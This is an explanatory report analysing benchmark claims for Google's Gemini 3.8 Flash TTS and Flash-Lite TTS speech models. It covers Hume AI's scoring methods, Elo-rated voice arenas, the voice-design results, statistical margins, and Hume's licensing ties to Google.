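# Speech-generation benchmark results of Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS

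## The two models, the claims made for them, and how speech quality is scored

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. Publishers use it to narrate audiobooks, studios to dub video, and companies to run telephone lines and voice assistants. On 23 September 2026 Google released two TTS models, Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS and Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS, and reported that they led several benchmarks, which are standard tests that compare systems on the same tasks. The benchmarks come from different organisations, and the listeners' tasks range from rating speech out of five to judging whether a code or a date was spoken correctly.

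### The models

The two models share most of their features and differ mainly in price and purpose. *Google launches two benchmark-topping speech generation models* (Deutscher, 2026) describes Flash TTS as having better audio, and Flash-Lite TTS as cheaper and faster. Google intends Flash TTS for games, audiobooks and podcasts, and Flash-Lite TTS for dubbing and voice agents (programs that hold spoken conversations), according to *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026). At launch, Flash TTS supported 130 languages and Flash-Lite TTS supported 101.

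Only Flash TTS offers voice design, which means creating a synthetic voice from a written description instead of a recording. For example, a developer can ask for a warm documentary narrator and then adjust the accent, age or pitch. Flash-Lite TTS therefore has no result on Hume AI's Voice Design Benchmark. The restriction appears in a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Speech generation*, the product page with the company's own score tables, but is easy to miss in the press coverage. Deutscher, for example, writes about custom voices without mentioning that only one of the models can make them.

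Voice cloning, which Google calls voice replication, copies a person's voice from a short recording. Google asks for about 30 seconds of audio and proof of the speaker's consent. Constantin attributes the feature to Flash TTS, while Google DeepMind does not limit it to that model. Cloning matters for the scores because one of the leaderboards tests every model with the same cloned voices.

Both models also accept directions for how to read a script. According to Google's developer guide, *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)*, the models treat the script as a strict transcript, so directions must be marked separately from the words to be spoken. An instruction for a whole turn, such as "whispered urgently", goes in a separate field beside the text. A momentary event, such as a cough or a short pause, goes inside the script in angle brackets. These instructions are called style tags, and Hume AI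 scores how well a model follows them. A script can also have two speakers, each with their own voice and directions, and Hume AI scores two-speaker speech too.

The natural comparison for both models is their predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, which Google released on 15 April 2026. It was already a strong system. Google's launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, reports a rating of 1,211 on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Google includes the older model in its tables for the Overall Quality Index and Voice Arena, so readers can check whether the new models improve on it as well as whether they beat their rivals.

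### The claims

Five results make up the case for the new models. Google published three of them and Artificial Analysis announced the other two.

| Evaluation | Run by | Result claimed | Claimed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall Quality Index | Hume AI | Flash TTS first, Flash-Lite TTS second | Google |
| Voice Design Benchmark | Hume AI | Flash TTS first overall | Google |
| Voice Arena | Probably VoiceArena | "Top positions" in seven languages | Google |
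| Pronunciation Robustness | Artificial Analysis | First place | Artificial Analysis |
| Provider Voice Arena | Artificial Analysis | Second place | Artificial Analysis |

Hume AI is a startup that builds and tests voice systems. Its founder, Alan Cowen, co-wrote Google's announcement of the models, *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello* (Rechis and Cowen, 2026). The Voice Arena that Google cites is probably the one that published *What 44,000 Human Votes Reveal About Where Text-to-Speech Models Actually Fail* (VoiceArena, 2026), a June report on nine models in six languages. Google's seven languages are those six plus Mexican Spanish.

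The technology site SiliconANGLE summed this up in a headline calling both models "benchmark-topping." Deutscher's article under that headline reports more narrowly that Flash TTS and Flash-Lite TTS took the first two places on Hume AI's quality benchmark and outperformed several competitors in several languages on Voice Arena. It does not mention the Voice Design Benchmark or Artificial Analysis. In the Chinese financial press, 杨's *谷歌将文本转语音并入Gemini模型家族* reported only the two Hume AI results.

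*Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* (Keverenge, 2026) gave a more careful account, noting that ElevenLabs, a rival speech company, still scored higher than Google in two of Hume AI's categories. Google's phrase "top positions" also covers third place for Flash TTS in English, behind Flash-Lite TTS and a model from the company Cartesia.

"Benchmark-topping" is accurate for Flash TTS on the two Hume AI benchmarks and partly accurate elsewhere. The claim also depends on which competitors were included. On 2 August 2026, Speechify's Simba 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus held the top two places on Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS in third. Neither company appears in the tables Google published for the 3.8 models, where the outside competitors are ElevenLabs, Cartesia, OpenAI and Inworld. Beating those four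 is a real result, but the tables don't show how the new models compare with the two systems that listeners on that leaderboard had liked best the month before.

### Marks, votes and correctness

For a long time engineers scored synthetic speech mostly by machine. A common measure is word error rate, the proportion of words a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the audio. This measures whether speech is intelligible but not "whether it sounds alive", in the words of the documentation for TTS Arena, a public voting site for speech models. Hume AI's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* also argues for going beyond automatic measures, including software that estimates how good a recording would sound to a person. The benchmarks behind the five claims rely instead on human listeners, in three ways.

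The oldest way to score speech is to play a listener one clip and ask for a rating. A listener might hear a sentence that the model was supposed to whisper and rate the whisper from 1 to 5. Researchers call this a Likert rating, and the average over many listeners is a mean opinion score. Hume AI relies largely on ratings. Ratings are especially useful for measuring traits separately. A test can rate expressiveness and how well two speakers stay distinct, and a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Ratings also show how good each model is, as well as how the models rank. If every model in a test is poor at accents, all of them will get low ratings, whereas a ranking would still put one first.

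Listeners use the rating scale differently. One may give a clip a 4 and another a 3, and the same listener may score a clip lower after hearing a very good one. Panels, instructions and sample texts also vary between studies. Minixhofer (2025) warns in *TTSDS2* that mean opinion scores are not easily comparable between studies. That project gathered more than 11,000 listener ratings to test automatic measures against them. Within a single study, the problem is that scores cluster near the top of the scale. On Hume AI's test of single style tags, Flash TTS leads Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS by 0.03 points, and Google gives no margin of error for judging whether that difference is meaningful.

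Google's lead claim is that the two models rank first and second on an overall index, which combines ratings into one score. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), by Hume AI's own researchers, concludes that voice AI should be evaluated by a profile of separate capabilities rather than a single aggregate score.

In a blind pairwise comparison, a listener hears two clips of the same text, without model names, and picks the better one. This avoids the problem of listeners using a rating scale differently. Voice Arena and both of Artificial Analysis's arenas work this way. The method suits small differences because the listener can compare the clips directly. The listener's choice also reflects whatever they care about, including qualities that a rating form's designers didn't think to include.

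Because of that breadth, a vote alone doesn't show why a listener preferred one clip. The listener may have liked its natural rhythm, found the other voice grating, or heard the other model stumble over a date. Artificial Analysis deals with part of the problem by running two leaderboards, one where each model uses its maker's own voices and one where all models use the same cloned voices. Other groups ask follow-up questions. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, an April 2026 study of Indian languages with more than 120,000 comparisons, raters also judged each pair on six traits, including intelligibility, liveliness and hallucinations (words that were not in the script). The researchers could then estimate which traits influenced the choices.

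Votes largely reflect the errors that listeners notice. VoiceArena let its evaluators tag defects as they voted. Clips tagged for severe mispronunciation won 5.1% of their comparisons and clips tagged for invented content won 8.3%, against 45.1% for clips with no tag. VoiceArena notes that these figures are associations, because one clip can have several faults, but they suggest that frequent garbling makes a high rating hard to earn. A misread digit that the listener doesn't catch has no effect on the vote, and VoiceArena describes pairwise voting as a record of perceived quality rather than an objective measure of correctness. A vote also can't show whether both clips were good or both were bad.

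Correctness judgements fill that gap. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes a Pronunciation Robustness test in which reviewers hear sentences with difficult passages marked in advance, such as "Chapter XVII" or an email address, and answer whether the model read each passage naturally and correctly. The score is the share of yes answers among all yes and no answers. It is easy to interpret, and it does not fall just because a better rival appears. The test ignores nearly everything else. A flat, tiresome voice that reads every code correctly can outscore a lovely one that misreads a Roman numeral, and mistakes outside the marked passages do not count. That may be the right priority for a bank's telephone line, but an audiobook publisher would also want to look at the votes and ratings.

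### From votes to Elo ratings

Pairwise votes need one more step before they become a leaderboard. The simplest approach is to count each model's wins, but a model that has mostly faced weak opponents will then look better than it is. Leaderboards therefore commonly convert votes into Elo ratings, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often listeners will prefer the higher-rated one:

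expected preference = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

If one model is rated 100 points above another, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. Then 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, so listeners should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. The expected share is 50% for equal ratings, about 51% for a 10-point gap, about 57% for 50 points, and about 76% for 200 points.

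Artificial Analysis calculates the ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each system has a single strength and that the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the two systems' strengths. A computer then finds the strengths that would make the listeners' actual votes most probable. Because it uses all the votes together, a win over a strong opponent raises a system's rating more than a win over a weak one, and two systems that have never been compared directly can still be rated relative to each other through shared opponents.

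Assuming that each model has a single strength is a simplification. A model that narrates well but reads out codes badly gets one rating, which depends on the mix of texts the leaderboard used. The rating is also estimated from a limited number of votes, so Artificial Analysis publishes a 95% confidence interval with it, the range of values reasonably consistent with those votes. On 2 August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS had a rating of 1,212, give or take 13, from 2,978 samples. It ranked third, but the votes were compatible with any place from third to fifth. Luna TTS, the next model down, was 7 points behind, which by the formula is a preference of 51% to 49%, a difference few customers would notice.

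Only the gaps between scores on a leaderboard are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every model would leave each prediction unchanged. The operator therefore has to set the scale, which Artificial Analysis does by fixing one model at 1,000. Another leaderboard may use a different reference point, and it will have its own competing models, texts and listeners, so scores from different leaderboards can't be compared directly. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS had 1,212 points on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in August, but Google's table of Voice Arena results gives it 1,051 in English. Entering both scores into the formula would predict that listeners prefer the model to itself about 72% of the time.

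The size of the score gap between two models can depend on how the vote handles ties. Artificial Analysis makes every listener choose, whereas VoiceArena allowed ties, and 39.8% of its matchups ended in one. Suppose 40% of listeners hear no difference between two models and 64% of the rest prefer the first. If the analyst throws out the ties, the gap is 100 points. If the same listeners hear the same audio but must choose, and the undecided split evenly, the first model wins about 58% of all votes and the gap shrinks to about 59 points.

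The leaderboards' names are easy to confuse. Voice Arena, which Google cites, covers several languages. Artificial Analysis separately runs Provider Voice Arena, which tests English in each maker's own voices, and Controlled Voice Arena, which uses cloned voices. TTS Arena is another separate site. The picture captions in Keverenge's article mistakenly attribute Voice Arena to Hume AI.

Ranks also go out of date quickly. In early August, Simba 3.2 had the highest rating on Artificial Analysis's provider-voice board, at 1,229. Artificial Analysis's *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* now gives the highest rating as 1,349, for Qwen-Audio-3.1-TTS-Plus, a newer version of the model that was second in August.

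## Hume AI's Overall Quality Index

Google reports first and second places on Hume AI's Overall Quality Index, which come from a row labelled "Overall Reliability x Expressiveness" on Google DeepMind's product page. Hume AI has not published a method for the index, though it has published a large benchmark, Real World VoiceEQ, whose dimensions include reliability and expressiveness. The benchmark shows how Hume tests speech, but its results differ too much from Google's table for the index to be simply the benchmark's reliability score multiplied by its expressiveness score.

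### How Real World VoiceEQ works

Hume released Real World VoiceEQ on 15 July 2026. It covers TTS, voice agents that listen and reply, models that analyse recordings, and speech recognisers. The TTS part has 30 evaluations in seven dimensions. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, the benchmark's technical paper, reports tests of 31 system configurations. A configuration is a model with a particular interface or host, so some models count more than once. Google's entries were Gemini 2.5 Flash TTS, Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS. The 3.8 models came out two months later, so the paper has no scores for them.

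The test uses 496 prompts, which the researchers fixed before they reviewed any audio. A prompt might be an audiobook passage, a line that needs sarcasm, or a string of letters and digits. Each system speaks each prompt three times, since a TTS model can read the same text differently each time. Some systems could not do every task, and the total came to 39,460 clips.

Each system normally used its maker's default voice and settings. The default voice was Kore for the Gemini models and Rachel for ElevenLabs. The results therefore describe one voice per model, and a listener who dislikes Kore may rate Gemini lower for it.

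People then rated the clips. Most were native English speakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and Hume recruited them through its own research platform. Where a prompt switched into another language, Hume used native speakers of that language. Raters wore headphones and heard one clip at a time, in sessions of up to ten clips drawn at random from different systems. They didn't know which system had produced each clip.

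At least three people rated each clip. Most questions used a Likert scale from 1 to 5, but some about correctness were yes-or-no questions. Each person answered several questions and some clips appeared in more than one study, so the average clip received about 20 ratings. Hume's final TTS benchmark contains 785,679 ratings.

In an example Hume AI gives from its test of humorous delivery, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS scored 4.33 for how funny the joke was, 4.00 for the intonation of the punchline and 3.67 for voice quality. Qwen3-TTS, an open model from Alibaba, scored 2.67, 1.00 and 1.00 on the same questions. Fractions like these are typical of small panels. For example, two ratings of 4 and one of 5 average 4.33.

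To combine answers from evaluations of different difficulty, the researchers average the main questions for each system and prompt, then convert the averages into z-scores within each evaluation. A z-score is a score's distance from the evaluation's average, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread of the scores). If the systems average 3.0 for sarcasm with a standard deviation of 0.5, a score of 3.5 has a z-score of +1. On an easier evaluation with an average of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a score of 4.4 also has a z-score of +1.

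Next comes a mixed-effects model, a statistical method for separating several influences on the same data. In outline, it treats a score like this:

score = quality of the system + leniency of the rater + ease of the prompt + chance

The model estimates these parts together so that a system doesn't lose points because its clips happened to reach strict listeners. Each dimension's score is the unweighted average of its evaluations. To check the grouping, the researchers test whether each evaluation ranks the systems in roughly the same order as the rest of its dimension. They flag any evaluation whose best correlation with a dimension is below 0.30, and review the groups by hand.

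The paper doesn't explain why its published dimension scores are numbers such as 3.97 and 3.64, which look like marks out of five, when z-scores centre on zero. Presumably the researchers converted the results back to the original scale or displayed a different average. Without an explanation, it is harder to connect the published scores to any later index.

### The July results

Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS did best at performance and worse at consistency. The table gives the highest score in each dimension and the position of Google's model.

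| Dimension | What the prompts test | Highest score | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting and role fit | Narration, sports commentary, comedy | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, 3.97 | First |
| Expressiveness | Emotion, sarcasm, implied meaning | Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, 3.64 | First |
| Reliability | Drug names, codes, structured data | Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS, 3.89 | In the top five |
| Voice identity | Staying the same speaker under emotional or physical strain | Fish Audio S2 and Cartesia Sonic 3.5, 3.53 | Outside the top five |
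| Language stability | Foreign phrases, and words with two pronunciations | Inworld TTS-1 Max, 3.55 | Outside the top five |
| Long-form stability | Long readings without drift or loss of quality | Kokoro-82M, 3.54 | Outside the top five |
| Acoustic quality | Clean audio without distortion or dropouts | Cartesia Sonic 3.5, 3.37 | Outside the top five |

Gemini 3.1's lower standing on voice identity could partly result from its more expressive delivery. The researchers found that some systems keep a consistent voice while producing only weak versions of the laughs, screams and gasps in their instructions. A model that barely changes its delivery is less likely to sound like someone else. The paper doesn't test this explanation for Gemini in particular.

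Some of the first-place leads are very narrow. On long-form stability, Kokoro-82M scored 3.54, Cartesia Sonic 3.5 scored 3.53 and IndexTTS2 scored 3.52. The standard deviations given beside the scores are not confidence intervals, and the paper lists paired statistical testing as future work, so a difference of 0.01 is no reason to choose one model over another.

No system reached the top five in all seven dimensions. Fish Audio S2, an open-weight model that others can download and run, came closest, with four. The comparison Google published in September does not include it.

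### What is known about the index

Google's page gives the index's name, its two components and the scores of eight systems, but not the formula, the number of raters or the test date. The July paper doesn't mention an Overall Quality Index and states that it does not combine the TTS results into a single score.

In August, Hume AI's profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, listed leaderboards for VoiceEQ, speech recognition and automatic judges, but none for the Overall Quality Index. The startup's homepage in November promoted VoiceEQ and did not mention the index either.

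It is also unclear who ran the test. Deutscher reports that Google "evaluated its new models using" a benchmark developed by Hume. Google may have run the test itself or commissioned Hume to do it.

The index is not simply the product of the VoiceEQ scores for reliability and expressiveness, each divided by 5. In the July figures, Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS scored 3.64 out of 5 for expressiveness, or 0.728 as a fraction. Even with a perfect reliability score, the product would be only 0.728, but Google's table gives the model 0.783.

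Different scaling could explain the higher number but not the order of the systems. In July, Gemini 3.1 was in the top five for both reliability and expressiveness, and Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 was in the top five for neither, so any formula that rises with both scores would have ranked Gemini 3.1 higher. On the index, Cartesia's newer Sonic 3.6 leads Gemini 3.1 by 0.840 to 0.783.

It is more likely that the index measures at least one of its two components differently from the July benchmark than that Cartesia greatly improved its model between versions. Sonic 3.6 has the lowest score in Google's table for following style tags, which would be surprising if the model had just become much more expressive.

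The rows below the index in Google's table cover human-like variation across turns, two-speaker scripts and single style tags. The July paper also lists no evaluations under those names. These results may come from a later version of VoiceEQ or from a custom test. A custom test is plausible because Hume AI offers them to AI companies on the same platform it used for VoiceEQ, but neither company has confirmed it.

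If the "x" in the label means multiplication, a system with balanced scores ranks above one with the same average but uneven scores. Suppose reliability and expressiveness are each measured from 0 to 1. One system scores 0.85 on both, and another scores 1.0 for reliability and 0.7 for expressiveness. Both average 0.85, but multiplying the scores gives 0.72 for the first system and 0.70 for the second.

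Multiplying the scores is sensible for a speech index because a good audiobook voice, for example, has to be expressive and also get names right. In a simple average, a very high score on one quality can make up for a low score on the other. Multiplying makes that harder, since two fractions can only multiply to 0.920 if both are at least 0.920.

Multiplication also enlarges differences between good systems. If one system scores 0.9 on both qualities and another scores 0.8 on both, the products are 0.81 and 0.64, so a gap of 0.10 becomes 0.17. Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS leads its predecessor by 0.137 on the index. If the index is a product and both qualities improved equally, each would have risen by only about 0.07.

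### Google's scores

Google's full table for the index and its companion tests is below, sorted by overall score. A dash means Google gives no result for that test.

| System | Overall: reliability x expressiveness | Human-like variation | Two speakers | Single style tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 0.920 | 4.58 | 4.14 | 4.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash-Lite TTS | 0.914 | 4.51 | 4.10 | 4.32 |
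| Cartesia Sonic 3.6 | 0.840 | 3.40 | – | 3.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 0.783 | 3.95 | 3.60 | 4.31 |
| ElevenLabs v3 conversational | 0.769 | 4.97 | – | 3.97 |
| OpenAI gpt-4o-mini-tts | 0.740 | 4.22 | – | – |
| ElevenLabs v3 | 0.706 | 5.00 | 3.85 | 3.89 |
| Inworld TTS-2 | 0.576 | 3.76 | – | 4.15 |

The new models clearly lead the others in the table on overall score. Flash TTS scores 0.080 higher than Cartesia Sonic 3.6, the best outside competitor, and 0.214 higher than ElevenLabs v3. It improves on Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS by about 17%. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance unless the test is very noisy.

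The order of the two new models is much less certain. Flash TTS leads Flash-Lite TTS by 0.006, a gap that a few different raters or prompts could plausibly reverse. Based on the index, a customer who needs neither voice design nor the extra languages has little reason to pay more for Flash TTS.

ElevenLabs v3 scores 5.00 on human-like variation and its conversational version scores 4.97, both ahead of Flash TTS at 4.58. Google explains that lower scores mean speech that is "flatter or wilder than a human across turns". Such variation matters in a long conversation or a dramatised scene, where a listener hears many turns.

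Google doesn't explain how it measures that variation. If ElevenLabs v3's 5.00 were an average of listener ratings, nearly every listener would have had to give it the top mark, whereas the best dimension score in Hume's July tests was 3.97. It looks more like a capped score, perhaps one that software calculates by comparing the speech with recordings of people. In that case, the scale can't register any improvement beyond ElevenLabs v3's score.

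Human-like variation also has a rank correlation of exactly zero with the overall index across the eight systems. ElevenLabs v3 ranks first on variation but seventh overall, while Cartesia Sonic 3.6 ranks last on variation but third overall. Eight systems are too few to prove that the qualities are unrelated, but the overall index is a poor guide for a developer choosing a model for natural variation.

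On single style tags, Flash TTS scored only 0.03 points higher than Gemini 3.1. The older model was already ahead of every outside competitor, so there may have been little room to improve. Inworld TTS-2, which is last on the overall index, ranks fourth here with 4.15, behind the three Gemini models. Customers whose scripts already work with one tag at a time would have little reason to upgrade based on this result alone.

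The gain is larger on two-speaker scripts. Flash TTS scores 4.14 and Flash-Lite TTS 4.10, up from 3.60 for Gemini 3.1. Both new models now score higher than ElevenLabs v3, the only outside competitor with a result, at 3.85. This supports Google's claim of "major improvements" in what it calls dual-speaker screenplay control.

Google makes the same claim for long-form stability, but the table has no row with that name. On the closest one, human-like variation across turns, Flash TTS scored 4.58, up from 3.95 for Gemini 3.1. Hume's July test of long-form stability instead measured whether the voice stayed recognisably the same and whether audio quality declined over the course of a reading. Gemini 3.1 missed the top five on that test. Scores for the new models on a test like July's would be more informative for audiobook publishers than anything in the September table.

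The competing models also differ in age. The July paper lists release dates of March 2025 for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini-tts and June 2025 for ElevenLabs v3, so both were more than a year old when Google published its comparison. Cartesia's and Inworld's models were newer. The 0.080 lead over Cartesia is therefore better evidence of Google's standing in September 2026 than the 0.180 lead over OpenAI.

### One score or a profile

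Hume's researchers prefer a profile of separate scores to an average because naturalness, expressiveness, voice stability and reliability were largely independent in their tests. An expressive system whose voice drifts and a steady one that sounds dull could get the same average across the seven dimensions, even though a theatre producer would want the first and a pharmacy the second.

There is still a good case for an aggregate score. A company usually has to pick one model, so someone has to decide how much each quality matters. A published formula shows those weights and applies the same ones to every system. With a profile, readers have to choose the weights themselves, and they may know less about speech than Hume does.

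An overall score can also make it harder for developers to advertise only the tests they won. In July, Google, Cartesia, Fish Audio, Inworld and the maker of Kokoro could each have truthfully claimed first place in at least one dimension. This safeguard works only if the formula is set before the results are known and then published, and Hume AI has not published the formula for its Overall Quality Index.

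Hume uses averages where it considers them appropriate. Each VoiceEQ dimension is an average of several evaluations. For speech recognition, the July paper averages word error rates across four sets of recordings and ranks ElevenLabs Scribe strongest overall. Those error rates share a unit, but reliability and expressiveness do not, since the first concerns tasks such as reading a drug name correctly and the second concerns tasks such as sounding sad when the script calls for it.

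Which dimensions the index includes matters even more than how it combines them. If the index defines its components as the benchmark does, it combines two of the three dimensions in which Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS reached the top five. It leaves out the four in which that model did not reach the top five, which are voice identity, language stability, long-form stability and acoustic quality. A system could therefore rank first on the index even if its voice changed noticeably over a chapter.

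The choice of qualities did not guarantee Google a win, since Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS came fourth of the eight systems on the same index, behind Cartesia. The two qualities are reasonable choices because most customers need speech that is both correct and expressive, but "overall quality" is a broad name for an index that combines only those two.

### Hume AI's ties to Google

Hume founder Alan Cowen, who co-wrote Google's announcement, was the startup's chief executive until January 2026. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* cites a WIRED report of 22 January that Google DeepMind had signed a licensing agreement with Hume, under which it would also hire Cowen and several of Hume's top engineers.

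Hume confirmed the licence and Cowen's move in a statement that appears in ContentEngine's *Hume AI Appoints New CEO*. The statement describes a non-exclusive licence to "certain technologies", so Hume can also license them to other companies. In it, Cowen praises Hume's data and evaluation business as what leading AI companies need. Hume continued as a separate company. Its new chief executive came from the data company Appen, according to HIT Consultant's *Hume AI Taps Appen Veteran Andrew Ettinger as CEO* (2026).

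International Finance reports that Cowen and the other former Hume employees would work on Gemini's voice features. It also quotes Ettinger, who told TechCrunch that Hume would be "infusing" the licensed technology into Google's processes. These reports don't establish that Hume's technology went into the 3.8 TTS models, but the agreement was meant to help products of this kind.

The connection was public eight months before the launch, but readers of the scores may not have known about it. Google DeepMind's page cites Hume's index without mentioning the licence or Cowen's former job. Deutscher names Cowen as a Google employee and Hume as the benchmark's developer but does not connect the two. Hume's July paper, which Cowen did not co-author, ranks a Google model first in three of seven dimensions and does not mention the licence either.

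There is no evidence that Hume adjusted any scores in Google's favour. In the results Hume published in July, six months after the deal, Gemini 3.1 was outside the top five in most dimensions. Google's own September table ranks that model behind Cartesia overall and ranks ElevenLabs first for human-like variation. Hume also has a commercial reason to be fair. It says on its homepage that it works with five of seven leading AI labs, and biased results would give the others a reason to leave.

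A more plausible concern is that Google's models have learned to suit Hume's tests. Hume sells evaluations and, on the same platform, collects human preference data that developers can use to train models. If Google used such data, or Hume's methods for scoring expression, it would have trained Gemini 3.8 toward the same idea of good speech that the index measures. Some of the resulting gain would be real, because the data come from human listeners, but the models might lead by less with another company's prompts and raters.

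Hume's researchers examined 11 speech recognisers and found that most showed signs of having adapted to popular public tests. Some reproduced known mistakes from the official transcripts instead of transcribing what was in the recording. The researchers recommend test material that developers can't access during development. Neither Hume nor Google has published whether Google had access to the index's prompts or paid for the evaluation.

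## Hume AI's Voice Design Benchmark

Hume AI's Voice Design Benchmark tests whether a system can create a new voice from a written description. The description might ask for an elderly Scottish storyteller with a raspy voice. The system speaks a script in the new voice, and the score depends on how well the result fits the description. Many different voices could fit the same description, so there is no original recording to check the result against, as there is in voice cloning.

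Google DeepMind reports four results for three systems.

| System | Overall, English | Multilingual | Accents | Single voice qualities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | 71.4 | 3.82 | 60.8 | 74.6 |
| ElevenLabs Voice Design v3 | 70.8 | 3.65 | 45.4 | 76.6 |
| Inworld Voice Design | 69.8 | 3.57 | 35.8 | 76.3 |

Flash-Lite TTS and Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS have no scores because neither can design voices, so the benchmark can't measure progress since April. It compares a new Google feature with two products already on the market.

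### What is known about the test

Google's page doesn't give the descriptions, the number of raters, the questions they answered, the test date or any margin of error. It doesn't explain the scales either. The multilingual scores are presumably averages on a scale from 1 to 5. The other scores could be percentages or marks out of 100. An accent score of 60.8 might mean that listeners accepted 60.8% of the accents or gave them an average mark of 60.8.

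The benchmark is probably part of Hume's Voice Controllability Leaderboard. Hume introduced the leaderboard on 17 September 2026, six days before Google's launch, in a post by Hoon Shin, Shahbaz Mogal and Alice Baird listed on Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs. According to Hume's benchmark page, *Real World VoiceEQ*, its controllability analysis covers whether models can create a requested voice (voice design), follow delivery instructions and stay in a defined role.

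Hume uses acoustic measurements, automated graders and human raters, depending on the quality being measured. Its benchmark page doesn't specify the mix for voice design, which could affect the scores. In July, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* found that automated judges agreed with people most when they had a clear target to check, and much less when the task required listening for fine detail. An automated grader might therefore reliably judge whether a voice is female but not whether it sounds world-weary.

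Human raters are also limited, especially in judging accents. If Hume used the same mostly British and North American pool as in July, many raters would have been judging accents they rarely hear. A listener in Ohio may not be able to tell a Nigerian accent from a Ghanaian one, and might prefer an exaggerated imitation to an accurate accent.

In October, the overall TTS scores on Hume's benchmark page matched Google's Overall Quality Index to two decimal places for all eight systems, so the method behind the index is public. Hume uses TOPSIS, which scores each system by how close it comes to an ideal combination of expressivity and reliability, so the "x" in Google's label doesn't mean that Hume simply multiplies the two. The page has no similar explanation of the voice design scores. One would be especially useful because Hume's founder co-wrote Google's announcement.

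### A narrow lead overall

Flash TTS ranks first overall, 0.6 points ahead of ElevenLabs and 1.6 ahead of Inworld. In the press, 杨 reported its score of 71.4 and first-place rank but not the competitors' scores, so readers could not tell how close the result was.

If the scores are percentages of yes answers to a question such as "Does this voice match the description?", 1,000 independent answers per system would give a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 4 points for the difference between two systems. Narrowing that to plus or minus 0.6 points, the size of the lead, would take roughly 44,000 answers per system. Hume's entire July benchmark averaged about 25,000 ratings per system across its 30 speech evaluations. Ratings on a graded scale would usually require fewer answers, but without a published margin of error, the three systems are best treated as roughly level overall.

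The accent result is much stronger, with Flash TTS leading ElevenLabs by 15.4 points and Inworld by 25.0. On the same assumptions, about 80 answers per system would be enough to distinguish Flash TTS from ElevenLabs, so chance in the ratings is unlikely to explain the lead. However, a test with only a few accents could favour a model that happens to do those accents well.

It is odd that such a large lead on accents becomes such a small lead overall. If the overall score is a weighted average that includes accents, then:

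overall lead = (accent weight × accent lead) + (remaining weight × lead on everything else)

If accents made up 10% of the score, they would contribute 1.54 points to Flash TTS's lead over ElevenLabs. The actual lead is only 0.6 points, so Flash TTS would have to be about 1 point behind ElevenLabs on everything else. ElevenLabs would be ahead on the rest of the test if accents counted for more than about 4% of the score.

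Hume may calculate the overall score in another way, but the result for single voice qualities fits this pattern. Flash TTS comes last on these, 2.0 points behind ElevenLabs and 1.7 behind Inworld. Google doesn't define "voice qualities", but phoneticians use the term for traits such as breathiness and creakiness, and Google's label, "Single Tag", suggests that each prompt asked for one trait at a time. By the same rough method, it would take about 3,500 answers per system to distinguish a 2.0-point gap from chance, so this last place is also uncertain.

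The overall scores can't be a simple weighted average of only the scores for accents and single voice qualities. Accents would need a weight of 23% for Google, 19% for ElevenLabs and 16% for Inworld, but the weight should be the same for all three. Other traits probably count too, and some may be so easy that they barely separate the systems. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026), a technical report on another speech model, tested voice design trait by trait and found that most systems matched the requested gender almost perfectly but had the most trouble with timbre, the characteristic colour of a voice. Including an easy trait like gender in an average pulls the systems' scores closer together.

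For a game studio that needs a cast of regional voices, the accent result is more useful than the overall score. If the accent score of 60.8 is a percentage, many attempts still fail, but a designer can generate several voices and keep the best one. If each attempt had an independent 60.8% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one suitable voice 94% of the time, compared with 84% for ElevenLabs and 74% for Inworld. The real figures are probably lower, because a model that can't do a particular accent is likely to fail at it every time.

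The studio would also need the chosen voice to stay the same over hundreds of lines, but none of the four results is labelled as a test of that.

In the multilingual test, Flash TTS leads ElevenLabs by 0.17 and Inworld by 0.25. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, those gaps are about 4% and 6% of its range, proportionally larger than the overall English lead. But Google doesn't list the languages tested. If there were only a few, a customer could infer little from the result about most of the 130 languages that Flash TTS supports.

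### How the descriptions affect the result

*Hume's Octave TTS Understands Context, Outperforms ElevenLabs* (Shapiro, 2025) describes a simpler comparison that Hume ran in 2025, when it released its own speech model, Octave. Hume used Gemini to write suitable dialogue for each of 120 voice descriptions. Octave and ElevenLabs Voice Design then each produced three samples per description, and 180 raters compared the samples without knowing which system had made them.

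Octave won 71.6% of trials on audio quality, 57.7% on matching the description and 51.7% on naturalness. The naturalness result is very close to a tie, though Shapiro concludes that Octave sounds more natural. If each rater had judged ten pairs, the margin of error would have been about 2.3 points either way, more than Octave's 1.7-point lead over an even split.

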